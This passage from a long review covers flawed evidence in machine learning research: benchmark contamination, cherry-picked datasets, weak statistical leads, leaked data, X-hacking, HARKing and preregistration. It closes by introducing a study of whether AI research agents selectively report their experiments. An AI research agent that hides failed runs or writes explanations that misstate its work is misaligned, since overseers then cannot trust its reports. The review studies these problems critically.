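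The team does not rule out leakage. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their problems, and those tools could have passed the solutions to a developer. After the final runs, the team also noticed that two questions left a convention unspecified, and it accepted the conventions it had seen in the agents' answers. This post hoc choice could have changed the score by at most four points.

Many of the problems are variations on published calculations. For example, a contributor might take a recent paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and ask for the same quantity in four dimensions. The models had probably read the original papers. Removing web access had little effect, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised much of the literature. Having read the papers is contamination under Angulo and colleagues' definition only if the test is claimed to measure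 something other than applying known methods to a new case, and Chandra and colleagues do not claim that. They call the tasks "turn-the-crank" problems and note that agents have not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The result is good evidence that the models generalise to new calculations of a familiar kind, but it is little evidence of how well they choose which calculation to do.

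Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because they have no known answer to leak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The AI results were not concentrated in problems that a single counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

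Selecting the best of many attempts can inflate a score, but it also can't make a valid proof wrong. If a company reports the best accuracy from 10,000 random seeds, that accuracy is partly luck. But if it generates 10,000 attempted proofs and publishes the one that a computer has checked, the theorem is true regardless of how many other attempts failed.

Unreported failures affect what we can learn about ability from a list of successes. If a company announces 30 solved problems, it may have tried 60 and solved half of them, or tried 6,000 and solved one in 200, and the announcement would look the same. If someone instead chooses 100 problems by a rule that doesn't depend on whether AI solved them, the unsolved problems stay in the count, and others can compare a rate of 32 out of 100 with earlier periods. A ranking by mentions in papers would depend on the outcome if it included mentions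 from after the solution, because a solution attracts papers. Solved problems would then move up the list and make the rate too high.

Even a properly fixed list gives the share of problems resolved in a period, not the chance that an attempt will succeed. Several laboratories may have tried the same problem many times, and their failed attempts go unreported. These missing failures hardly matter for judging how quickly mathematics is changing, but someone deciding whether to give a model a new problem would also need the number of attempts. TheoPhysEval comes closer to measuring the chance of success, because its 50 problems were fixed before the final runs and its score counts the failures.

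## Audits of published papers: selective claims and explanations written after the results

Research papers also omit failed attempts. A paper on a new deep learning method usually has a table in which the method beats rival methods (the baselines) and a passage on why it works. Its authors chose which datasets, baselines, metric, seeds and trials to report, and they may have written the explanation after seeing the results. Auditors have only the paper and sometimes the code.

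### Grad student descent

Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", in which a student changes a network by trial and error until further small changes bring no gain, and only then comes up with an explanation. The network may by then differ from the baseline in a dozen ways, while the published explanation covers only one. An ablation study, which removes the components one at a time, could show which of them matter. Gencoglu and colleagues say that many papers on automated machine learning, where a program does the searching, lack such a study. They cite one experiment in which leading methods for designing networks automatically did no better than random search, and another in which random search was competitive on two tasks. Without a comparison to random search, researchers could credit a search strategy with gains that came from trying many networks.

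They call pursuing records in this way "SotA-hacking", after "state of the art", the usual term for the best result so far. A team can also get a record by using extra training data, combining several models, or implementing the baseline badly. Most unsuccessful trials stay unpublished, partly because authors hold them back and partly because journals prefer positive results. Other teams then waste time repeating them.

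### Choosing the datasets

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, calculated what a team can achieve by choosing its datasets after seeing the results. Suppose that a new method is no better than the old one on average. Its advantage on each dataset is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 datasets, the chance that at least one shows an advantage significant at the 5 per cent level is

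$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

Even if a reviewer insists on results from many datasets, the team can report only the 10 of its 20 datasets on which the method did best. The average advantage on those is about 0.77, and the standard error for 10 datasets is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, so the result is 2.4 standard errors above zero and looks significant. With the best 50 out of 100, it is more than five standard errors above zero. Komiyama and Maehara proved that, with enough datasets, a team can make a useless method look significantly better while reporting almost half of them.

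Another comparison covered two real methods on 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, on most of them, yet someone reporting selectively could still claim that logistic regression was better. The proposed remedy is for an inspector to draw more datasets without regard to the results and check whether the average advantage is the same.

If the method really is better on the 10 reported datasets, only the datasets the team left out would show that its lead does not extend to others. The audits below do not measure how often this happens.

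### Leads too small for their test sets

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about image classification and 221 about segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours). More than 80 per cent claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13 per cent of the classification papers and 10 per cent of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy for the classifiers. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

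For each paper with enough data, the auditors estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. In classification, the only informative images are those that exactly one method gets right. If the winner alone is right on $x_1$ images and the runner-up alone on $x_2$, the probability of a false claim is roughly

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{x_1+x_2}}\right).$$

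(The auditors used an exact Bayesian version, which starts with no preference for either method.) A paper's accuracies and test set size give the difference $x_1-x_2$, but not the sum. The sum also depends on how often both methods are right on the same image, which papers rarely report. The auditors therefore measured this rate for five networks on 12 other medical tasks and assumed the median, 67 per cent, for every paper.

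The estimated probability was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and 53 per cent of the segmentation papers. It was above 30 per cent in 58 per cent of the classification papers and 25 per cent of the segmentation papers.

The assumption of 67 per cent does not suit accurate classifiers. Two methods with accuracies of 90 and 89 per cent must both be right on at least 79 per cent of the images. In such cases the auditors used the nearest possible value, here 79 per cent, which implies that no image defeats both methods. Yet Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet networks tend to get the same pictures wrong. The table shows the probability of a false claim for these two accuracies if the methods share no mistakes, and if both are wrong on 7 per cent of the images:

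| Images that both methods get wrong | 500 test images | 4,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 8% |
| 7 per cent | 20% | 1% |

A one-point lead on 500 images is therefore weak evidence under either assumption. But the auditors' advice to test such a lead on at least eight times as many images may be too strict for methods that share many mistakes. The auditors repeated the analysis with higher and lower rates of agreement and reached the same overall conclusion.

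The 86 per cent is not the share of claims that are false, because a claim with a 30 per cent probability of being false is still more likely to be true, and the calculation caps the probability at 50 per cent. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers and 131 of the 221 segmentation papers reported enough to be included. The calculation treats each published comparison as the only one the team made. If a team had picked the best of several versions of its method using the same test images, the true probability would be higher.

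### Leads that depend on a few tasks

Many benchmarks average a model's scores over several tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, asks whether the model with the higher average is also better in the ways readers tend to assume. If model A scores 70 on each of four tasks and 95 on a fifth, while model B scores 72 on each of the four and 82 on the fifth, A has the higher average, 75 to 74, but loses on four of the five tasks.

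Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails any of three tests:

- The average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks. In the example, it is about 0.15 times.
- The winner must do better on more than 60 per cent of the tasks. A does better on 20 per cent.
- It must take the removal of more than 20 per cent of the tasks to overturn the ranking. Here, removing the fifth task is enough.

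Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, comparing up to 20 top models in pairs on each. Between 39 and 75 per cent of the comparisons were fragile. Over all 1,702 comparisons the rate was about 52 per cent, though it was below half on four of the ten leaderboards. (The paper also says that fragility stays above 50 per cent on all ten even with more lenient thresholds, which contradicts its own table.)

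A lead can be real even if it is fragile. The removal test is especially harsh because it removes the winner's best tasks first, and it was the test most often failed on eight of the ten leaderboards. Many of the comparisons were also between models well below first place, for which nobody claims a record. On the language benchmark that Oh studied most closely, however, fragility was highest among the top ten models.

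On a time-series benchmark, Oh found that 61.5 per cent of comparisons were fragile under average absolute error and 74.7 per cent under average squared error, with the same models and datasets. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the two metrics can rank models differently. If one model's errors are 1, 1, 1 and 5 and another's are 2.5 each time, the first has the lower absolute error (2 against 2.5) and the second the lower squared error (6.25 against 7). A team that computes both can report whichever favours its method. Oh audited leaderboards rather than individual papers, so the study does not show how often this happens.

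### Baselines under equal tuning

A new method can also look good because the older methods it is compared with score lower than they should. Checking this requires running the older methods again, which Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) did for metric learning in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together in an abstract space, which is useful for tasks such as image search. Papers in the field had often reported more than twice the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier.

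Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the comparisons. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet, an older network. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 43.5 per cent on a dataset of car photographs, against 33.9 for GoogleNet. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters, but the paper did not mention this. According to a comment in the code, the freezing added two points on one dataset. Most papers also had no validation set. They checked the test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the best value.

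The low scores for the two classic methods, the contrastive and triplet losses, seem to come partly from a 2016 paper. Its implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and triplets, and set one parameter to 1 when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of reporting new runs of the methods. One common metric was also misleading, because untrained networks with random parameters scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on a dataset with about 20,000 classes.

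For the re-run, Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same image processing. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of search on validation data, then trained it ten times with the best settings. The table shows how often the closest image to a test image belonged to the same class, in per cent:

| Method | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
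| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On birds, the contrastive loss from 2006 had the highest score of all 14 methods. On cars and products, the best newer methods beat it by three to four points, with margins of error of about half a point or less. There had been some progress, then, but far less than the papers reported. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had also compared popular methods under the same constraints, on the hypothesis that improper comparisons hid their true ranking. According to Musgrave and colleagues, it did not address tuning on the test set.

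They add that if a gain does not exist, the paper's explanation of it must be wrong. This is slightly too strong, since a method could change the network as the paper describes without making it more accurate. But the paper would then have no result to support its explanation.

### Data leakage

Data leakage means that a model has access during training to information it should not have. Contamination of language models is one form. Christodoulou and colleagues list others, citing a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that connects leakage with a reproducibility crisis in science based on machine learning. In target leakage, an input reveals the answer, as when the inputs to a model that predicts pneumonia include whether patients received antibiotics for it. In temporal leakage, a model meant to forecast events learns from data recorded after them. Leakage can also happen when researchers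 process the whole dataset before splitting it.

This last mistake sounds harmless, but it can produce an excellent score from pure noise. Suppose that a team has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 measurements per patient that are unrelated to the illness. The team picks the 20 measurements that correlate most strongly with illness among all 100 patients, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. By chance, the correlations of those 20 measurements average about 0.34 in size. A classifier that adds them up with the right signs will be correct on about

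$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.34\sqrt{20}}{\sqrt{1-0.34^2}}\right)\approx0.95$$

of the test patients, because those patients helped to choose the measurements. On new patients it would be right half the time.

The inflation here is much larger than in the experiments on tuning with the test set, where it was at most a few points. Leakage can occur without post hoc selection or HARKing, because it doesn't require anyone to prefer one result over another, but it can still lead people to accept a false hypothesis. A team that sees 95 per cent accuracy may write a biological account of the 20 measurements, and the results from the test patients will seem to confirm it. An auditor can sometimes find this mistake in the code, but may be unable to tell from the paper whether the team chose the measurements before or after the split.

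### Batch normalisation and the explanation that failed

None of these audits tests an explanation directly. Researchers did test one for batch normalisation, a method introduced by Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. A network learns from small batches of examples. For each value $x$ that a layer computes, the method subtracts the batch mean $\mu$, divides by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns:

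$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Batch normalisation cut the number of steps an ImageNet network needed to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. The network needed only 2.1 million when Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate fivefold and changed several other settings. The original network could not train at that learning rate.

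Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) attributed the improvement from batch normalisation to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Each layer takes its inputs from earlier layers, which keep changing during training, so it must keep adjusting to a shifting input distribution. On this account, normalisation helps because it holds that distribution steadier.

Ioffe and Szegedy offered some evidence from a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batch normalisation, the distribution of one typical value in the last hidden layer was more stable, and the network was more accurate. But batch normalisation could have caused both effects without one causing the other. Ioffe and Szegedy also wrote that they had "verified" that reducing the shift makes it possible to train deep networks with an older type of layer. Their experiment showed that batch normalisation makes this possible, but not that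 the reduced shift was the reason. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) cites Lipton and Steinhardt for the same criticism, that nobody had rigorously shown the shift to be the reason for the method's performance.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps training by making layer inputs more stable. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each batch normalisation layer. The noise's mean and spread changed at every training step, which restored the instability that the method was supposed to remove. If stability explained the method's success, the noisy network should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as the same network without noise, and much better than a network without batch normalisation, even though its layer inputs were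 less stable than those of the latter.

The original account fails even if each normalisation layer removes some of the noise added before it, because the distributions that supposedly had to be stable were unstable and the network with normalisation still learned quickly. This noise removal might explain why the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

The second experiment measured the shift itself. The gradient of a layer is the direction in which training is about to change its parameters. Let $G$ be that gradient before the earlier layers update, and $G'$ the gradient after they have updated. Santurkar and colleagues defined the internal covariate shift as the distance

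$$\lVert G-G'\rVert_2.$$

This distance was similar or larger with batch normalisation. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift without batch normalisation, but adding it made $G$ and $G'$ nearly uncorrelated. This evidence is less direct than the noise experiment because it uses a broader definition of shift than Ioffe and Szegedy did, and a defender of their account could reject that definition.

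Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so a gradient stays reliable over a longer distance and training can take larger steps. They measured this smoothness and proved supporting results for a single added layer. They also tried other forms of normalisation, which made the distributions less stable but still smoothed the loss and sped up training. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the first explanation was in 2015. However, they had tested stability by removing it while keeping the normalisation, and they did not run the equivalent test for smoothness, which would have made the loss rough again. Their experiments also concern training more than generalisation. Santurkar and colleagues suggest only tentatively that smoothness might explain why networks with batch normalisation often do better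 on test data.

The published record does not show whether the original hypothesis was post hoc. Ioffe and Szegedy say they derived the method from the premise of internal covariate shift, and they describe early experiments in which a cruder version of normalisation failed. But researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster on normalised inputs. The paper would fit equally well with Ioffe and Szegedy having extended that trick to the inner layers, seen that it worked, and thought of the covariate shift afterwards. The explanation's failure does not help decide between these histories, because an explanation can be right or wrong whether it was proposed before or after the results.

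Batch normalisation is still valued even though its original explanation failed. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award in 2025. The award talk, listed as ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), has the subtitle "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about the talk, reports that Ioffe discussed later research for and against the proposed reasons why the method works. A result can evidently be sound even when its explanation is wrong. The wrong explanation is more likely to do harm when someone uses it to predict what will work next, for example by designing a new method to stabilise distributions.

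### X-hacking

Authors can also choose which model to explain. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, use the title term to mean searching equally accurate models for one whose explanation supports a conclusion the analyst already wants. They give the example of an organisation that wants to show its decisions were not biased against a protected group.

The explanations in their experiments are SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose that a dataset records height twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, both on the same scale. Consider the models

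$$f(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2.$$

Every value of $w$ gives the same predictions and accuracy on any data where $x_1=x_2$. But SHAP credits $x_1$ with $w$ times its distance from the average. With $w=1$, the first record of height appears to explain everything. With $w=0$ it appears not to matter, and with $w=-1$ greater height appears to lower the prediction. Real inputs seldom duplicate each other exactly, but in simulations Sharma and colleagues could shift credit between inputs that shared information. They could not do this without losing accuracy when an input carried information that no other input had.

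They then tried 23 real tabular datasets. On each, they trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with default settings and noted its most important input. An automated program searched for other models for an hour, and they counted how many of the models more accurate than the random forest ranked that input outside the top three. None did on about a third of the datasets, and almost all did on a similar share. Where almost all did, even an honest analyst would probably have reported a different explanation, because the random forest's was the unusual one.

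A second program searched for accuracy and the desired explanation together. On 15 of the 23 datasets it found a suitable model within an hour, and on 14 of those in less than six minutes. But for 20 of the 92 targeted inputs, neither this search nor a random one found a suitable model in 12 hours.

This is another case of underspecification, in which the explanation varies. A new test set from the same source would not reveal the selection, because the chosen model's accuracy is real. But the models can behave differently on other data. If a clinic starts recording $x_2$ wrongly, the model with $w=0$ fails, while the model with $w=1$ is unaffected.

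Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the data could train many reasonable models and plot the distribution of their explanations. A published explanation at the far end of that distribution would be suspicious, though it could come from an unusual but honest choice. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that any published study used X-hacking. Their experiments show that it is easy on some datasets, but most of the models they tested were not deep networks.

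### What the papers leave out

Two teams could publish identical papers even if one predicted the result and ran a single experiment, while the other ran 40, kept the one that worked and then wrote the same prediction. Only the second team engaged in HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), but nobody could identify that team from the papers. Repeating the experiment on new data would help to show whether the finding is true, but not which team wrote its prediction after seeing the results.

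Auditors occasionally find traces of an unreported choice, such as the frozen parameters that Musgrave and colleagues noticed in the code. Such traces rarely show what the researchers expected before they saw the results, so none of these audits measures how common HARKing is in deep learning. Researchers could answer an anonymous survey, as psychologists have, though some would not remember HARKing or admit to it. A preregistered plan or a complete log of the experiments would be better evidence because it is dated. People seldom publish such records, but an AI research agent can produce them as it works.

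## Whether hypotheses should be fixed in advance

A dated plan would show whether a team made its prediction before it saw the results, but researchers disagree about how much the order matters. The invented team from earlier found that its new component failed to help with blurred photographs but raised accuracy on small objects by a point, and it now thinks the component preserves fine detail. How far should readers trust that explanation, given that the result suggested it?

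### Why HARKing might do harm

In *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni reviews the standard objections. One is that the result could not have refuted the explanation. If accuracy had risen on large objects instead, the team would have thought of a different explanation. On Deborah Mayo's account, a result supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a severe test, one that would reliably have exposed an error in the hypothesis. The team's first benchmark was not such a test.

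Choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results also invalidates the significance test, as choosing among 20 datasets does. If a team tested 20 kinds of photographs separately at the 5 per cent level and reported only the result for photographs of small objects, readers would greatly underestimate the risk of a false positive.

The failed prediction about blur also goes unreported. Gencoglu and colleagues point out that leaving failures unpublished makes it harder to explain the successes. A method may also have failed only because it was poorly implemented, and another team could have fixed the implementation if it had known about the attempt.

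### Mohseni's reply

Mohseni accepts that HARKing undermines error control and severe testing, but argues that neither determines how many published findings are true. If every hypothesis in a field is false, every significant finding will be false too, however carefully researchers test. Mohseni therefore uses the false discovery rate, the share of significant findings that are false:

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+(1-\beta)\pi}$$

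Here $\pi$ is the share of true hypotheses among those tested, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the probability that the test detects a real effect.

The formula does not depend on when the researcher chose the hypothesis. Suppose 2 of the team's 20 hypotheses are true and the power is 80 per cent. The team can then expect 1.6 true and 0.9 false significant results, so about 36 per cent of its significant findings are false. If it had picked one of the 20 at random beforehand, a significant result would also have been false about 36 per cent of the time. Testing all 20 produces more false findings and more true ones, in the same proportion.

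On this view, whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data matters only if it affects $\pi$, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A researcher with a good theory may make predictions that are true half the time, which lowers the false discovery rate to 6 per cent. HARKing loses that advantage because it draws on every hypothesis that happens to fit the data. Predicting has no such advantage if researchers' judgement is no better than chance. Mohseni shows that, when all hypotheses are equally plausible, reporting the one with the lowest p-value gives fewer false findings than predicting does.

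That last result concerns only whether an effect exists. Picking the strongest of 20 results tends to exaggerate the size of the effect, just as picking the best of many models exaggerates the chosen model's accuracy. A paper could report a gain of 1 point when the real gain is 0.3.

Mohseni does not defend concealment, and one of the paper's models shows how it can mislead readers. In "fallback HARKing", a researcher tests a favourite idea and turns to others only if it fails. Suppose that each favourite idea has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that each researcher also has 20 alternatives, each with a 10 per cent chance. Fewer than 1 per cent of the significant findings about favourite ideas are then false, compared with 36 per cent of those about alternatives. About 10 per cent of all the significant findings are false, and if every paper presents its hypothesis as a prediction,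 readers can't tell which papers to doubt.

Open disclosure would solve that problem. Some researchers call it THARKing, for "transparent hypothesising after the results are known". The team would write that it had expected a gain on blurred photographs, found none, and noticed the gain on small objects afterwards.

### Checking the explanation on a new benchmark

Suppose that the team now tests for a gain on small objects on a new benchmark. The hypothesis is post hoc for the old benchmark but a real prediction for the new one. With the same threshold and power, each significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by $0.8/0.05=16$. The table shows the share of findings that would be false:

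| How often such hypotheses are true | Significant on the first benchmark | Significant on both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (prediction from a good theory) | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% (found by searching the results) | 36% | 3.4% |

A post hoc hypothesis that passes the new test is therefore more reliable than a good prediction that has passed only one test. The objections about severity and error rates no longer apply, because a useless component has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the new test. The two sides disagree mainly about how much to believe a post hoc hypothesis before that test.

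In deep learning, as Gencoglu and colleagues say, theory rarely predicts which design choices will work. Predictions made in advance may therefore be little better than explanations found afterwards. If so, a team gains less from fixing its hypothesis early than from testing it again on new data.

The team must run only one new test, and must define "small" and choose the metric before looking at the results. If it tries five new benchmarks and reports whichever one works, a useless component has a 23 per cent chance of passing. If the new benchmark comes from the same source as the old one, success shows that the gain was not luck, but the gain could still depend on something peculiar to that source.

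Even two successes would be stronger evidence that the component helps with small objects than that fine detail is the reason, because it might help for some other reason. To test the explanation, the team would need a case where the alternatives predict different results. For example, it could remove fine detail from the photographs and check whether the component's advantage disappears.

### How preregistration and results-blind review work

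To preregister a study, researchers describe their hypothesis, data and planned analysis on a site such as AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the plan private until they publish. They may depart from it later, but should report the changes.

Gencoglu and colleagues propose going further and involving reviewers before there are any results:

1. The researchers submit a clear hypothesis and a design for the experiments.
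2. Reviewers, preferably without knowing who the researchers are, assess the plan and suggest improvements.
3. Once the plan is accepted, the researchers run the experiments.
4. The journal or conference publishes the paper whatever the results, with a thorough discussion.

They call this "results-blind" review, though it is usually called a registered report. They concede that it would not suit every publication process, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

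*Results-blind Reviewing* (Beel, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a different procedure. Researchers submit two versions of a finished paper, one with the results removed. Reviewers first decide in principle whether to accept the version without results, then read the full paper and make a final decision. This reduces the bias against negative results, although the bias could return at the second stage if reviewers reject papers with disappointing numbers. The procedure does not prevent HARKing, because the researchers may have seen their results before they wrote the hypothesis.

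| Procedure | Dated plan before the results? | Reviewers judge the study before seeing the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Yes | No |
| Registered report | Yes | Yes |
| Results-blind review of a finished study | Not necessarily | Yes, at the first stage |

### Forms for machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, adapted preregistration to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They had found only four papers that mentioned the practice in the field's main archive. Their questions for an experiment cover the hypothesis, the measure of success, the parameter settings, and how the researchers will split the data. The form also asks why the researchers chose those data. Before an error analysis, researchers should write down which errors they expect and how they will sample the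 outputs, which makes it harder to pick flattering examples afterwards.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken object that in their own work, their "most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". The suggested answer is to explore first and then preregister a replication, which the team with the gain on small objects could do with a new test set, for instance.

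In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) split the preregistration form into two parts because a team usually can't name its final model before training. Before any training, the team states the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After choosing a model on validation data, but before opening the test set, it records the model's details, any changes to the plan and any earlier access to the test data.

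Fixing the question early matters because different questions can give very different results on the same data. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of how widely posts spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was almost 100 per cent accurate, largely because very few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. A team that tried both could publish the first result as a success without misusing the test set.

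Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students could choose from 12 outcomes and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit before training. Five of the six saw benefits in the form, but when the interviewers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. With six students and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the form improves research, but it suggests that a form alone won't stop people from reusing a test set.

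### Objections

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) answer van Miltenburg and colleagues in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic of preregistration. The sceptic defends some HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) with a story about two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a rival does better on three datasets and publishes this result, vaguely suggesting that she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he has three on which the technique he expected to win does so.

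Ann's paper is more useful, but she could have reported the same finding without pretending to have predicted it. Søgaard and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should be able to reclassify a preregistered study as exploratory. The story also shows a limit of preregistration. Bob never changed his hypothesis, so a plan would have stopped him only if it had named the datasets.

Reused data are a more serious problem. In a clinical trial, researchers can register their plan before the data exist. But most language research uses public datasets, so a researcher can run the experiment, see what works and register a plan for it the next day. The date on the plan doesn't show what the researcher had already seen. The supporter in the dialogue replies that this is a reason to collect new test data.

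Søgaard and colleagues also warn that preregistration could make publication bias worse by encouraging safe predictions. They argue that negative results are harder to establish, because one setting is enough to show that a technique can help, while showing that it never helps would require trying every setting. That is true of sweeping claims, but a registered prediction can be as narrow as "this version will improve accuracy on these four datasets", which one experiment can refute.

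Some of their objections concern incentives. A researcher might register an idea to claim it, discouraging others from working on it, and then never run the experiment. People who have publicly made a prediction may also try harder to rescue it.

Søgaard and colleagues would therefore require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical or legal decision support. They say the field corrects its mistakes quickly in other areas, but Musgrave and colleagues found that metric learning papers had copied the same unfairly low baseline scores for several years.

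Most of these objections are predictions about how researchers would behave, and there is little evidence from machine learning to test them. The Royal Society's *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration* (2024) summarises Abel Brodeur's research in economics, which found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. When researchers also registered a detailed analysis plan, the evidence was consistent with a reduction in both. More careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so the plans may not be the whole cause of any reduction.

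### What happened at the workshops

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) tested pre-registration at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *The pre-registration experiment*. They invited papers without experimental results, and reviewers assessed the arguments and planned experiments.

The volume that followed, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research), contains only completed papers, 23 in all, so readers cannot tell from it how many accepted proposals the researchers abandoned. At least one talk on the workshop's programme, about antagonistic agents, has no paper in the volume.

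At least four of the 23 papers report that the main idea failed, according to their abstracts in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research:

- Three features of a simulated cerebellum did not make it significantly harder to fool with altered inputs.
- A hybrid of a neural network and a quantum circuit achieved no meaningful results on two Atari games.
- A network's estimates of its own uncertainty did not significantly improve its predictions when a mechanical system changed.
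- Limiting the number of learning rules in a network, which the researchers expected to improve generalisation to changed environments, led to poor performance.

The last two concern generalisation to new conditions, and such failures might well have stayed unpublished under ordinary review. The study of learning rules also shows that one failure can settle little. It attributed the failure to a difficult optimisation problem and noted that parallel research had reduced the number of rules by another route. Positive results remained common, and one paper reported a new record in video generation.

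The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, saying in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* that they had received several requests to do so. They accepted ten proposals, listed in *Pre-registration in a nutshell* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2021). Their reference numbers run up to 29, which suggests roughly 30 submissions. Researchers learned of their acceptance in October 2021 and had until the following spring to submit results. The second review checked only that they had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments, so papers could not be rejected for negative results. The proceedings followed, with a preface by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022).

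The workshops showed that researchers can complete this process within about a year and use it to publish failures. They did not show that it makes findings more reliable, because the researchers were volunteers and there was no comparison group that had worked on similar ideas under ordinary review.

Some later efforts deal with results after the experiments are over. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which accepted 18 of 35 submissions in its first year, 2020, scheduled a meeting for May 2025. In 2026, NeurIPS offered several ways for reproducibility papers from a machine learning journal to enter a reproducibility challenge. Both efforts can reveal failures, but neither requires researchers to record when they formed their hypotheses.

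### A fixed hypothesis on a narrow dataset

Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that a team can preregister a test on unrepresentative data, or with a metric that poorly reflects practical use. If Zech and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that their pneumonia model's AUC would exceed 0.9 on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, they would have been right, but the model would have done just as badly in Indiana.

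A plan can help with this problem if it also specifies the outside data. Before running the model anywhere new, a team could list ten hospitals, chosen by a stated rule, and the largest drop in accuracy it would accept. It could not then quietly leave out the hospitals where the model failed. The results would still be weak evidence about hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those at the ten listed.

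## Experiments with AI research agents

A human researcher can't forget results they have seen, so nobody can check whether they would have proposed the same hypothesis if the data had come out differently. This check is possible with an AI research agent. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that a language model keeps nothing from one run to the next except what is reloaded from stored files. A new run with the same instructions and a clean copy of the files recreates the earlier situation, except for the randomness in the model's output. An experimenter can change one thing, such as a test score, and see whether the agent's choice changes. The software that runs the agent can also log every message, command and result, including experiments left out of the paper.

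### Which study a system reports

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine learning study and write the paper. The researchers invented a task so that it could not have been in the training data of the underlying language models. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

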